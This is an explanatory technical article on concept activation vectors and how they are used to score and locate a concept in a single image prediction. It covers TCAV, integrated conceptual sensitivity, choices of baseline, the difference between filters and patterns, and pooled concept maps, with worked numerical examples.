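# Concept activation vectors for single predictions: scoring and locating a concept in one image or text

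## Concept vectors and what a class-level score leaves out

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that stands for a human concept such as "striped" or "grass". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, as part of a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). An analyst can use TCAV to test whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras, and the result is one number for the whole class of zebras. TCAV does not require retraining the network, and it can test concepts that nobody considered during training. Several groups have since adapted CAVs to single predictions. Their methods score how much a concept mattered when a network classified one image or text, or map where in it the network detected the concept.

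### Layers, channels and feature maps

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from the output of the layer before it. The final layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the network then converts the logits into probabilities.

Most of the work on CAVs concerns convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. Together, the channels make up the layer's feature maps. Each cell corresponds to a region of the original image, so a layer with 512 channels of 7 × 7 cells outputs 25,088 numbers, 512 for each of 49 regions. Early layers have finer grids and respond to simple features like edges and colours, while later layers have coarser grids and respond to larger and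 more complex patterns, up to whole objects.

A single channel may not correspond to anything a person would name, and a concept can be spread over many channels. A CAV is therefore a vector that gives a weight to every activation in the layer, and the pattern of weights represents the concept.

### Learning the vector from examples

To build a CAV for "striped", the analyst collects positive examples (photographs of striped things) and negative examples (usually random photographs). The sets can be small. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. Each photograph is then a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The CAV points from the negative examples towards the positive ones, and there are two common ways to find it.

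The original way to find a CAV is to train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the concept's side. These classifiers rarely separate the groups perfectly. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts their usual accuracy at 80 to 95%.

The other way is to average the activations of each group and subtract:

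$$v = \text{mean}(\text{positive activations}) - \text{mean}(\text{negative activations})$$

The classifier's normal and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The concept raises the activation of the first and doesn't affect the second, but an unrelated feature, such as the photograph's brightness, raises or lowers both together. The classifier separates the examples best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the effect of brightness. Its normal therefore has a negative weight on the second neuron, even though the concept doesn't affect that neuron. Given enough examples, the difference of means points along the first neuron only.

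Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors and measured their effect on three image sets in which they controlled the concept: time stamps printed on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of synthetic birds. Because they could produce the same image with and without the concept, they knew the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one standard network, the difference of means was closer to that direction, while the classifier's normal was better at telling the two groups apart. They therefore suggest that the classifier may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present, and the difference of means for measuring how the output changes with it. The difference of means is also faster to compute. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation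 Vectors*, cite a speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression, a common choice of linear classifier.

Either way, the vector depends on the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that its variance across draws of random photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to about a tenth. But if most of the striped things in the positive set are red, the CAV may stand for "striped and red", however many random photographs are used. The CAV can also encode position. The original method flattens the feature maps into one long list, with a separate weight for each channel at each place in the grid. Nicolson and colleagues showed that this makes it possible to learn a vector for "stripes on the left" as distinct from stripes in general, which matters a good deal when the vector is used to locate stripes.

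### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

A CAV by itself has nothing to do with zebras. To connect the two, TCAV uses the gradient of the zebra logit, which is a list with one entry per activation: how fast the logit changes as that activation rises slightly and the others stay put. Write $f(x)$ for the layer's activations on image $x$, $h_k$ for the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class $k$, and $v$ for the CAV, scaled to length one. The conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept on image $x$ is

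$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The dot product multiplies the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adds the results. For example, in a layer with two neurons, a gradient of (3, −1) and a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) give a sensitivity of 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Moving the activations by 0.01 in the direction of "striped" then raises the zebra logit by about 0.018.

The TCAV score is the share of a class's examples whose conceptual sensitivity is positive:

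$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{\text{number of examples } x \text{ of class } k \text{ with } S_k(x) > 0}{\text{number of examples of class } k}$$

If 180 of 200 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity to "striped", the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes the prediction towards the class in almost every photograph. A score near 0 usually means that it pushes the prediction away, and a score of 0.5 means that it has no consistent direction. Even a meaningless set of photographs will produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ from 0.5.

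The score depends only on the sign of each image's sensitivity, not its size. If every zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 0.01 to one concept and 5 to another, both concepts get a score of 1. Kim and colleagues noted this and said that one could use the magnitudes instead. The hard cutoff at zero causes another problem, which *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) analyses. An image whose sensitivity is close to zero can count fully for the concept with one set of random photographs and fully against it with the next.

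A score of 0.9 also means that stripes did not push towards "zebra" on 20 of the photographs, without identifying them. That is acceptable for a summary of the class, but not much use to someone who wants to know why the network got one particular photograph wrong. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) have this situation in mind when they argue for explanations of single predictions in *Visual-TCAV*. The score also contains no information about location, because the dot product adds up every cell of every feature map.

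Conceptual sensitivity is computed for each image before the signs are counted, so it could be reported for a single image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, a 2022 paper on a rival method, accepts this but notes that the values are typically unstable because gradients in very deep networks are noisy. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, raise what seems to be a deeper problem. A gradient is the slope at one point and does not determine how far the output would move. The same high sensitivity may go with a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. The formula also does not check whether the concept is in the image. A photograph without stripes can have a high sensitivity to "striped", because the sensitivity describes how the output would change if the activations moved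 in the direction of that concept.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

An older family of methods explains single predictions rather than whole classes. A pixel saliency map takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to each pixel of one photograph and displays the results as a heat map, showing where in the image the logit is sensitive. Because it relies on the local slope, though, it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $x$, whose output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and it would be 0 if the input were 0, so the input is responsible for all of it. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient is zero and the input gets no credit.

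Their remedy, integrated gradients, is to add up gradients along the whole way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is a reference meant to carry no information, such as a black image, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) adds to its definition that the model should give it a score near zero. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a network output $F$, the attribution of the $i$-th input value is

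$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real photograph. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the total change in the input value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the input gets its full credit of 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral.

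That the credit comes out at exactly 1 is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy a property known as completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline,

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This makes each attribution a share of the difference in the logit between the image and the baseline. If the logit for "zebra" is 12 on the photograph and 0 on the black image, the pixel attributions sum to 12. They depend on the choice of baseline, and a black image is a questionable "absence of information" for a photograph taken at night.

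These methods cannot identify the concept. Nicolson and colleagues note that saliency maps show where the model focused but not what it focused on. If a map highlights a zebra's flank, an analyst still has to guess whether the model responded to the stripes, the colour or the outline of the body.

### Encoded, detected and used

Much confusion about CAVs comes from running together three questions that need separate evidence.

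A layer of the network encodes a concept if its activations contain enough information to tell inputs with the concept from inputs without it. This is a property of the layer and doesn't depend on any particular input. The usual test is the linear classifier's accuracy on new examples. Kim and colleagues found that colours are easy to separate throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rises in the later layers.

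A concept map shows where the network detects the concept in a given input by marking the regions whose activations resemble the CAV. The map can be blank, for example when the network encodes stripes well but the photograph has none.

A concept attribution is a number that measures how much one concept contributed to one class output for one input. Here, a prediction "uses" a concept if the concept contributed to the output.

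The most common mistake is to infer that a network uses a concept because its activations encode it. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to name the orientation of bars that were red or green and horizontal or vertical. Colour was independent of the right answer, and the network reached 100% accuracy on test pictures. They could still learn statistically significant CAVs for colour from its activations, and the TCAV score for colour was significant in two of the three layers. The same problem occurs in language models with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. In experiments with synthetic data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise and so was useless for the task. One explanation, given in the survey *Understanding AI from the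 Inside* (2026), is that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The same objection applies to a concept map, which is also computed from the activations alone and doesn't show what the rest of the network does with them.

A photograph of a golf ball on a lawn, an example from De Santis and colleagues, shows how the answers can differ. A classifier that has learned from thousands of ordinary photographs may well encode both "grass" and "dimples", and it should detect grass around the ball and dimples on it. Neither the accuracy of the CAVs nor the two maps can show how much each concept counted towards "golf ball". The TCAV score can't show this either, because the two concepts might have identical scores for the class even if one contributes far more than the other.

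Saliency maps do not show which concepts mattered in a single image either. When De Santis and colleagues applied integrated gradients and Grad-CAM (a saliency method that weights a layer's feature maps by their gradients) to such a photograph, the maps mainly highlighted the ball. They did not show that the grass had mattered, and they could not separate the dimples from the round shape, because both occupy the same pixels. The evidence that the grass mattered somewhat comes from the group's own attribution method, so the photograph illustrates the problem but does not prove that this network relied on the grass. If the ball were on a kitchen table instead, the network would still encode "grass", and the sensitivity of "golf ball" to "grass", measured as in the zebra example, might still be positive. But a sound attribution for "grass" should be close to zero, because there is no grass in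 the picture to detect.

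## How a concept's contribution to one prediction is calculated

Every image has its own conceptual sensitivity, so the simplest way to score a concept for one prediction is to report that image's sensitivity. A toy classifier shows the problem with this. Its last layer has two neurons with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$, and its logit for "zebra" is $3a_1 + 4a_2$. It chooses only between "zebra" and "not zebra", so it converts the logit $z$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at $z = 0$ and flattens out towards 0 and 1. Let the CAV for "striped" be (1, 0), so that stripes increase only the first neuron's activation.

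The gradient of the logit is (3, 4) whatever the activations are, so the sensitivity to "striped" is 3 for every photograph, with or without stripes. Most classifiers compute their logits as weighted sums of the last layer's activations, so at that layer a logit's sensitivity to a concept is also the same for every image, which makes it useless as a score for one image.

Taking the slope of the probability instead of the logit makes the score vary between images, but not in a helpful way. The slope of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability, and this is 0.09 both at $p = 0.1$ and at $p = 0.9$. Two photographs with these probabilities therefore have the same sensitivity, 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. But if the activations move one unit towards "striped", the first probability rises from 0.1 to 0.69 and the second only from 0.9 to 0.994, because the second photograph is close to saturation,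 the flat part of the curve where the probability can hardly rise further. At $p = 0.999$ the sensitivity is only 0.003, even if stripes raised the probability to that level from 0.5.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues apply to concepts the remedy that integrated gradients provide for pixels. Their score, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), adds up the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the image. The path runs through the activations of one layer and not through the pixels. Write $a$ for the image's activations at that layer, $a'$ for the baseline's, $v$ for the CAV at length one, and $p_k(a)$ for the probability of class $k$ that the rest of the network computes from $a$. Then

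$$\text{ICS}_k(a, a') = \big((a - a')\cdot v\big)\int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a' + \alpha(a - a')\big)\cdot v \; d\alpha$$

The first factor, the displacement, is how much further the image lies in the concept's direction than the baseline. The integral is the average sensitivity of the probability to the concept along the straight line between the baseline and the image. The product of the displacement and this average estimates how much of the change in probability comes from the change along the concept's direction.

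In the toy classifier, a photograph with activations (0.4, 0.25) has a logit of 1.2 + 1.0 = 2.2 and a probability of 0.90. If a black image produces the activations (0, 0), its probability is 0.5, and the displacement from it to the photograph in the "striped" direction is 0.4. Along the path between them, the logit rises from 0 to 2.2 and the probability by 0.40, so the sigmoid's average slope is 0.40/2.2 = 0.182 and the average sensitivity is 3 × 0.182 = 0.546. ICS is 0.4 × 0.546 = 0.218. By this score, stripes account for about 22 of the 40 percentage points by which the photograph's probability exceeds the black image's.

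ICS can differ between photographs that have the same raw sensitivity because it includes the displacement. A second photograph, with activations (−0.2, 0.7), has the same logit, probability and raw sensitivity as the first. But the second neuron produces that logit, and the photograph has less of the "striped" direction than the black image, so its ICS is −0.2 × 0.546 = −0.109.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Schrouff and colleagues used 50 points, which requires 50 gradient calculations instead of the one required for raw sensitivity. Modern hardware can run these calculations in parallel, but memory can be a tighter limit than computing time, because early layers of large image networks may have hundreds of thousands of activations per image.

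*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) uses integrated gradients to make the sensitivities less local, but then discards their magnitudes and calculates the share that are positive, as TCAV does.

### What to compare the image with

Schrouff and colleagues tried two groups of baselines. The first group is meant to carry no information. It includes a black image, a white image, random noise, the average of many images, and a maximum-entropy baseline. The maximum-entropy baseline is an activation near the original image's activation at which the network is as undecided as possible. With two classes, that means a probability of 0.5 for each.

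Whether a baseline is uninformative depends on the network. The network that classifies bars as horizontal or vertical gave the black image a 62% probability of "vertical" and the white image 100%. Random noise averaged 60%, but most individual noise images got close to 0% or 100%. Only the maximum-entropy baseline got 50%, as it is designed to. If the white image is the baseline and a photograph of a vertical bar also gets 100%, the total change is zero, so there is nothing to divide among the concepts even though the network classified the bar correctly and confidently.

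The second group uses the concept itself. The concept-forgetting baseline moves the image's activations back along the CAV by a chosen amount $\lambda$:

$$a' = a - \lambda v$$

The concept-occluding baseline moves them back exactly as far as the boundary of the linear classifier that produced the CAV. If $c$ is that classifier's constant term, so that it detects the concept when $a\cdot v + c$ is positive, then for a CAV of length one

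$$a' = a - (a\cdot v + c)\,v$$

Schrouff and colleagues describe this as the baseline with the concept removed. More precisely, it is a point where the concept classifier is undecided. Moving twice as far gives an activation that represents the opposite of the concept as strongly as the image's activation represented the concept.

Neither operation need correspond to an edit of the photograph, since there may be no image whose activations equal $a'$. Schrouff and colleagues also constructed an input that looked identical to the original but had the mirrored activations, which flipped the concept classifier's answer while the network's prediction stayed the same. They therefore warn against interpreting these scores as the causal effect of removing the concept from the picture.

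### Two cases with an exact formula

With the concept-forgetting baseline, the integral disappears. To see why, rotate the axes of the activation space so that the first axis is the CAV and the others are perpendicular to it. ICS is then simply the integrated gradient for the first axis. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so the attributions of all the axes sum to $p_k(a) - p_k(a')$. But the image and the baseline differ only along the CAV. The displacement on every other axis is zero, and so is its attribution, which leaves the whole difference to the concept:

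$$\text{ICS}_k(a, a') = p_k(a) - p_k(a')$$

The same argument applies to the concept-occluding baseline, which also moves only along the CAV. Two runs of the upper part of the network are enough to compute the score.

For the first photograph and $\lambda = 0.5$, the baseline is (−0.1, 0.25), with a logit of 0.7 and a probability of 0.668. ICS is 0.900 − 0.668 = 0.232. The score depends heavily on $\lambda$. It is 0.014 at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 0.90 at $\lambda = 100$, where the baseline's probability is nearly zero. A concept that hardly matters, with a sensitivity of 0.1, also scores 0.90 at $\lambda = 100$, but at $\lambda = 0.5$ it scores 0.005, about a fiftieth of the score for stripes. Schrouff and colleagues point out both extremes and leave the tuning of $\lambda$ to future work, although they used 100 in some of their experiments. They do not rescale the CAV to length one for these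 baselines, so the same $\lambda$ can also mean different distances for different concepts.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) also replaces the derivative with a finite step, by shifting an input's activations towards the concept and rerunning the rest of the network. Adding a concept and removing it can change the prediction by quite different amounts. A step of 0.5 towards "striped" raises the first photograph's probability by only 0.076, because the probability is already high, while a step back lowers it by 0.232. The step back seems more relevant for explaining a prediction that the network has made.

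The other formula applies to the last layer of a classifier with two classes, when the baseline is the nearest point on its decision boundary. Let $w$ be the weights of the logit, (3, 4) in the example, $b$ its constant term and $z = w\cdot a + b$ the image's logit. The shortest way to the boundary, where the logit is zero, runs along $w$:

$$a' = a - z\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The displacement along the CAV is therefore $z(w\cdot v)/\|w\|^2$. On the way from the boundary to the image, the logit goes from 0 to $z$ and the probability from 0.5 to $\sigma(z)$, so the average sensitivity is $(w\cdot v)(\sigma(z) - 0.5)/z$. Multiplying the two cancels $z$ and leaves

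$$\text{ICS}(a, a') = \cos^2(v, w)\,\big(\sigma(w\cdot a + b) - 0.5\big)$$

where $\cos(v, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the CAV and the weights. In the example, $\|w\| = 5$ and $w\cdot v = 3$, so the cosine is 0.6, and ICS is 0.36 × 0.40 = 0.144.

A weakness of this formula is that the image affects the score only through its predicted probability. Every concept gets a positive score if the probability is above 0.5 and a negative one if it is below, and ranking the concepts by the size of their scores gives the same order for every image. The second photograph gets the same score as the first, 0.144, even though it lacks stripes. The concept-forgetting baseline with a fixed $\lambda$ has the same weakness at this layer. The table compares the scores of the two photographs, assuming that the concept classifier detects stripes when the first activation exceeds 0.1.

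| Score for "striped" | Photograph with stripes (0.4, 0.25) | Photograph without stripes (−0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the logit | 3 | 3 |
| ICS, black image | 0.218 | −0.109 |
| ICS, nearest point on the decision boundary | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| ICS, concept-forgetting, λ = 0.5 | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| ICS, concept-occluding | 0.114 | −0.057 |

The third and fourth rows are therefore unsuitable at the last layer for judging whether the stripes in a particular photograph mattered. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is nonlinear, so the scores can differ between images with the same predicted probability, but the difference doesn't necessarily reflect the presence of the concept.

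### Why the scores do not add up, and what their sign means

ICS uses the integral from integrated gradients but lacks that method's completeness. When the axes are rotated so that the CAV is one of them, the integrated gradients of all the axes sum to the total change in probability. However, the CAV is only one of perhaps thousands of axes, and the others don't correspond to named concepts, so the scores for a handful of concepts may leave most of the change unaccounted for.

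The scores of several concepts can also add up to more than the change in the logit, because CAVs are rarely perpendicular to each other. With the black image as the baseline, the first photograph's 0.400 divides into 0.218 for "striped" and 0.182 for a concept in the direction (0, 1). Suppose a third concept, "zebra-like", has the CAV (0.6, 0.8). This CAV points in the same direction as the logit's weights, so the concept gets the full 0.400 by itself. The three scores then sum to 0.800, twice the actual change in the logit.

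A single concept's score can exceed the total change in probability. If the displacement is (1, 1) and the average gradient of the probability is (2, −1.8), the probability changes by only 0.2, but a concept along the first neuron gets a score of 2 and one along the second gets −1.8. Although Schrouff and colleagues rarely saw values above 1 in practice, a score of 0.2 does not mean that the concept accounts for a fifth of the prediction.

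If the baseline does not depend on the CAV, reversing the CAV flips the signs of both the displacement and the average sensitivity, which cancel in the product. "Striped" and its exact opposite therefore get the same ICS, although raw sensitivity changes sign. A positive ICS means that the image's position on the axis between "striped" and "not striped", relative to the baseline, favours the class. This may be because the image has stripes and stripes help, or because it has fewer stripes than the baseline and stripes hurt. An analyst has to look at the two factors separately to find out which.

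Reversing the CAV changes the concept-forgetting baseline, because a step away from stripes becomes a step towards them. The concept-occluding baseline also depends on the CAV, but reversing the concept classifier leaves its boundary in the same place, so the baseline and the score stay the same.

### Testing one image's score against chance

Schrouff and colleagues use a permutation test to judge whether an image's score differs from chance. The test repeats the calculation with shuffled labels and compares the CAVs first, then the scores.

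One way to test whether a layer encodes a concept is to train a CAV on each of 100 random resamples of the concept's training examples. The next step is to shuffle the labels "concept" and "no concept" ten times for each resample and train a CAV on each shuffled version. The layer passes the test if fewer than 5% of the CAVs trained on shuffled labels classify new examples at least as well as the real ones. An analyst who tests many concepts needs a stricter threshold, since some concepts will pass by luck.

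The analyst then computes the image's ICS with every real CAV and every shuffled one, and compares the two sets of scores. If they overlap heavily, the image's score for the concept is no different from what arbitrary directions produce. This test is similar to the original TCAV test. The TCAV paper describes comparing concepts with a fixed value of 0.5, but Schrouff and colleagues learned from TCAV's creators that the published code compares them with random CAVs.

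Schrouff and colleagues illustrate the comparison with three hand-picked photographs of zebras at different distances, using the last layer of an image classifier. As the zebra filled more of the picture, the score for "striped" rose and the score for "horse" fell. The scores for "dotted" and "zigzagged" stayed close to those of the shuffled CAVs. Over the whole class, these two concepts had TCAV scores of 0.18 and 0.0002, which would suggest that both push strongly against "zebra". The example is plausible, but three chosen photographs can't establish how often such scores are right. (The results with planted concepts and the user study come in later sections.)

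Real scores can also be too small to distinguish from noise. If the shuffled CAVs pointed in completely random directions, their average ICS with a fixed baseline would be the total change in probability divided by the number of dimensions. For a change of 0.4 in a layer with 2,048 activations, that is 0.0002. The score of a badly estimated CAV falls quickly towards the same level because the two-class formula squares the cosine. If the true direction of a concept coincides with $w$ and the estimate is 60 degrees off, the score falls to a quarter of its correct value. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that this is why their scores were tiny in wide early layers, where a very large number of weights must be estimated from a few hundred examples. They got larger scores in most layers when they added flipped and recoloured copies of the training photographs.

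A score that passes the test is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but the CAV may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. A CAV named "striped" that stands for "striped and red" passes easily, because shuffling the labels destroys the red pattern along with the stripes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for this by comparing the CAVs of related concepts. In their work on skin lesions, the choice of negative examples also substantially affected what a CAV stood for.

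### How the way of finding the vector changes the score

A CAV from a linear classifier and one from the difference of means can give opposite answers about the same prediction. Recall the layer with two neurons in which brightness, a distractor, affects both and the concept only the first. With each neuron as a channel of one cell, the activations are

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $d$ is the distractor. The classifier's CAV points along (1, −1), and the difference of means is (1, 0).

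The classifier's vector is clearly better at detecting the concept. A dim image with the concept might have the activations (6, 5) and a bright image without it (7, 7). The classifier's vector gives them scores of 1 and 0, but the difference of means gives them 6 and 7, which ranks the image without the concept higher.

For sensitivity, the difference of means works better than the classifier's vector. Suppose the rest of the network depends only on the distractor, so its output is $x_2$ and its gradient is (0, 1). Adding the concept to an image changes $x_1$ and doesn't affect this output. The difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 0, but the classifier's vector gives −1 (or −0.71 when scaled to length one), wrongly implying that the concept lowers the output. The classifier's vector can also miss a real effect. If the output is $x_1 + x_2$, adding the concept raises it by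 1, but the classifier's vector, (1, −1), gives a sensitivity of 0.

This example comes from a brain imaging paper, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), which uses it to warn against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where in the brain a signal originates. The paper distinguishes filters, which are weights for extracting a signal from the data, from patterns, which describe how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. A surgeon who mistook a filter for a pattern could cut in the wrong place. In another example from the paper, the second channel is almost uncorrelated with the condition to be detected (0.04), but the best classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92, because the second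 channel helps to cancel noise in the first.

The weight on a distractor can be arbitrarily large. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the optimal weights for a version of the example with general coefficients. If the distractor is ten times weaker in the second channel than in the first, the second channel needs ten times the weight of the first to cancel it. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes more generally that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights, which must change direction whenever the distractor does.

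Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is the covariance of each channel with the filter's output, divided by the variance of that output:

$$\text{pattern} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,\, w\cdot x)}{\text{Var}(w\cdot x)}$$

In the two-channel example, the filter's output is $s$. The first channel's covariance with $s$ equals the variance of $s$, and the second channel has zero covariance with $s$, so the pattern is (1, 0).

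Pahde and colleagues applied this distinction to CAVs. They compute a pattern-based CAV by predicting each activation from the concept label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from all the activations. When the label is only "present" or "absent", the pattern-based CAV equals the difference of means. In a two-dimensional test, they built a model that was insensitive to the concept and then rotated the distractor. The difference of means gave a sensitivity of zero at every angle, while the sensitivity from the classifier's vector changed with the distractor's angle, which is irrelevant to the concept. They also proved that the scale of the activations matters. If one activation is multiplied by 1,000, the concept's true effect on it grows a thousandfold, but the weight that an unpenalised logistic regression gives it shrinks to a thousandth. Rescaling the activations beforehand reduces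 this problem, though Pahde and colleagues say that most work on CAVs omits this step.

The error also appears in real networks. In one test with synthetic birds, the network had to rely on the wings to recognise the species. For some images, noise in the classifier's vector made the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones, so the sensitivity to "wing" came out negative. A few such errors have little effect on a TCAV score, which is calculated over many images, but a wrong sign in an explanation of one prediction reverses the concept's reported effect.

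Whether a distractor's weight is false depends on how importance is defined. A network that subtracts $x_2$ to remove noise from $x_1$ does depend on $x_2$. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) tentatively defines a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adopt a similar view and extend the filter-to-pattern conversion to single predictions of non-linear models. They approximate the model near one input with a linear one, then compute how each feature varies with that linear model's output among similar inputs. For pixels or measurements, importance can reasonably be defined by either dependence or association. The choice is simpler for a CAV, because the goal is to measure how the concept's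 presence changes the output, and the concept moves the activations along the pattern.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that the CAV from ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows. The strength of the penalty, which many users leave at its default, can therefore move a CAV from the vector of a lightly penalised classifier to the difference of means, or to somewhere in between. Schnoor and colleagues also devised an attack that alters the CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards a chosen sign, and traced this weakness to the rather arbitrary choice of images without the concept.

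ICS uses the same vector in both factors, but the two factors need different vectors. The displacement is a matter of detection, for which the filter is better, and the average sensitivity calls for the pattern. In the two-channel layer, with (0, 0) as the baseline, suppose first that the output is $x_2$. The classifier's vector then gives the image (6, 5) an ICS of 0.71 × (−0.71) = −0.5 for a concept that has no effect. If the output is $x_1$, the difference of means gives the image (7, 7) an ICS of 7 for a concept that is absent, because all the brightness is counted as the concept. Measuring the displacement with (1, −1) and the sensitivity with (1, 0) correctly gives zero in both cases. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) likewise assigns two directions to each concept: a decoding direction for detecting it and an encoding direction for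 how it appears in the activations. Schrouff and colleagues use the classifier's vector for both purposes, so their scores are most open to doubt where the activations contain strong distractors.

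## Maps made by comparing each image position with the concept vector

A photograph's ICS measures a concept's contribution but not where in the image the network detected the concept. In a convolutional network, the feature maps retain this location because each cell of their grid has its own list of activations, one per channel. An analyst can compare each list with the CAV and display the results as an image, which is the simplest kind of concept map. Visual-TCAV and ConEx build on this map to estimate how much the concept counted towards a class.

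### One weight per channel

The original CAV of Kim and colleagues, with its separate weight for every channel at every position, is too long to compare with a single cell. Averaging the CAV over the positions gives a pooled CAV, with one weight per channel. Write $v_{ijc}$ for the CAV's entry for channel $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $F_{ijc}$ for the image's activation there, and $H$ and $W$ for the height and width of the grid. The pooled CAV and the concept map are then

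$$p_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} v_{ijc}, \qquad M_{ij} = \sum_c p_c\,F_{ijc}$$

Each cell of the map is the dot product of the pooled CAV with that cell's activations. The average over all the cells is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = \sum_c p_c \Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} F_{ijc}\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the concept score of the whole image, computed by averaging each channel over the grid and taking the dot product of the result with the pooled CAV. The map therefore divides all of this score among the positions. The score is for the concept "striped", and the formula does not include the logit for "zebra".

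When a CAV is computed as a difference of means, pooling the example images' activations before subtracting gives the same vector as subtracting first and then pooling. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows this with a few lines of algebra. Averages over examples and over positions are both sums, so they can be taken in either order. With a linear classifier, however, training on pooled activations generally gives a different vector from training on the flattened layer and pooling the resulting vector.

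A 2 × 2 grid with two channels can show what pooling does. Suppose the stripes in the example photographs are all on the left. The difference of means for channel 1, which responds to stripes, would then be, say, 4 in the two left cells and 0 in the two right cells. For channel 2, which is more active in the random photographs, the difference is −1 in every cell. Pooling gives the weights (2, −1). The photograph to be explained has its stripes at the top right.

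| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Map, pooled CAV | Unpooled weights | Map, unpooled CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 | −1 | (4, −1) | −1 |
| Top right | 3 | 0 | 6 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −2 | (4, −1) | −2 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | (2, −1) | −1 |

With the pooled CAV, the striped cell stands out with a value of 6. The map's average is 1, the same as the score computed from the averaged channels (2 × 1 − 1 × 1). With the unpooled CAV, the striped cell gets 0 because that vector has no weight for stripes on the right, and the image's average score is −1. Flipping the photograph horizontally raises the unpooled average from −1 to 3 but leaves the pooled average at 1.

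After pooling, the vector can no longer represent a concept defined by its position in the image, such as the dark corners in the skin photographs that Nicolson and colleagues examined.

Most published maps then replace negative values with zero. In the example, this leaves 6 and 1 as the only nonzero values. The average over the grid becomes 1.75, which no longer equals the concept score. An image with a negative overall score can still produce a map with one bright cell.

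The cut-off also assumes that zero separates cells that show the concept from cells that don't. Many layers output no negative activations, so a pooled CAV with mostly positive weights gives a positive value almost everywhere, even where the concept is absent. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues correct for this by spreading the constant term of the concept classifier evenly over the cells. If the classifier detects stripes when the four cells sum to more than 2, they subtract 0.5 from each cell, and the map becomes −1.5, 5.5, −2.5 and 0.5. These values sum to 2, the classifier's output for the image. The difference of means has no constant term, so they put the threshold halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative examples.

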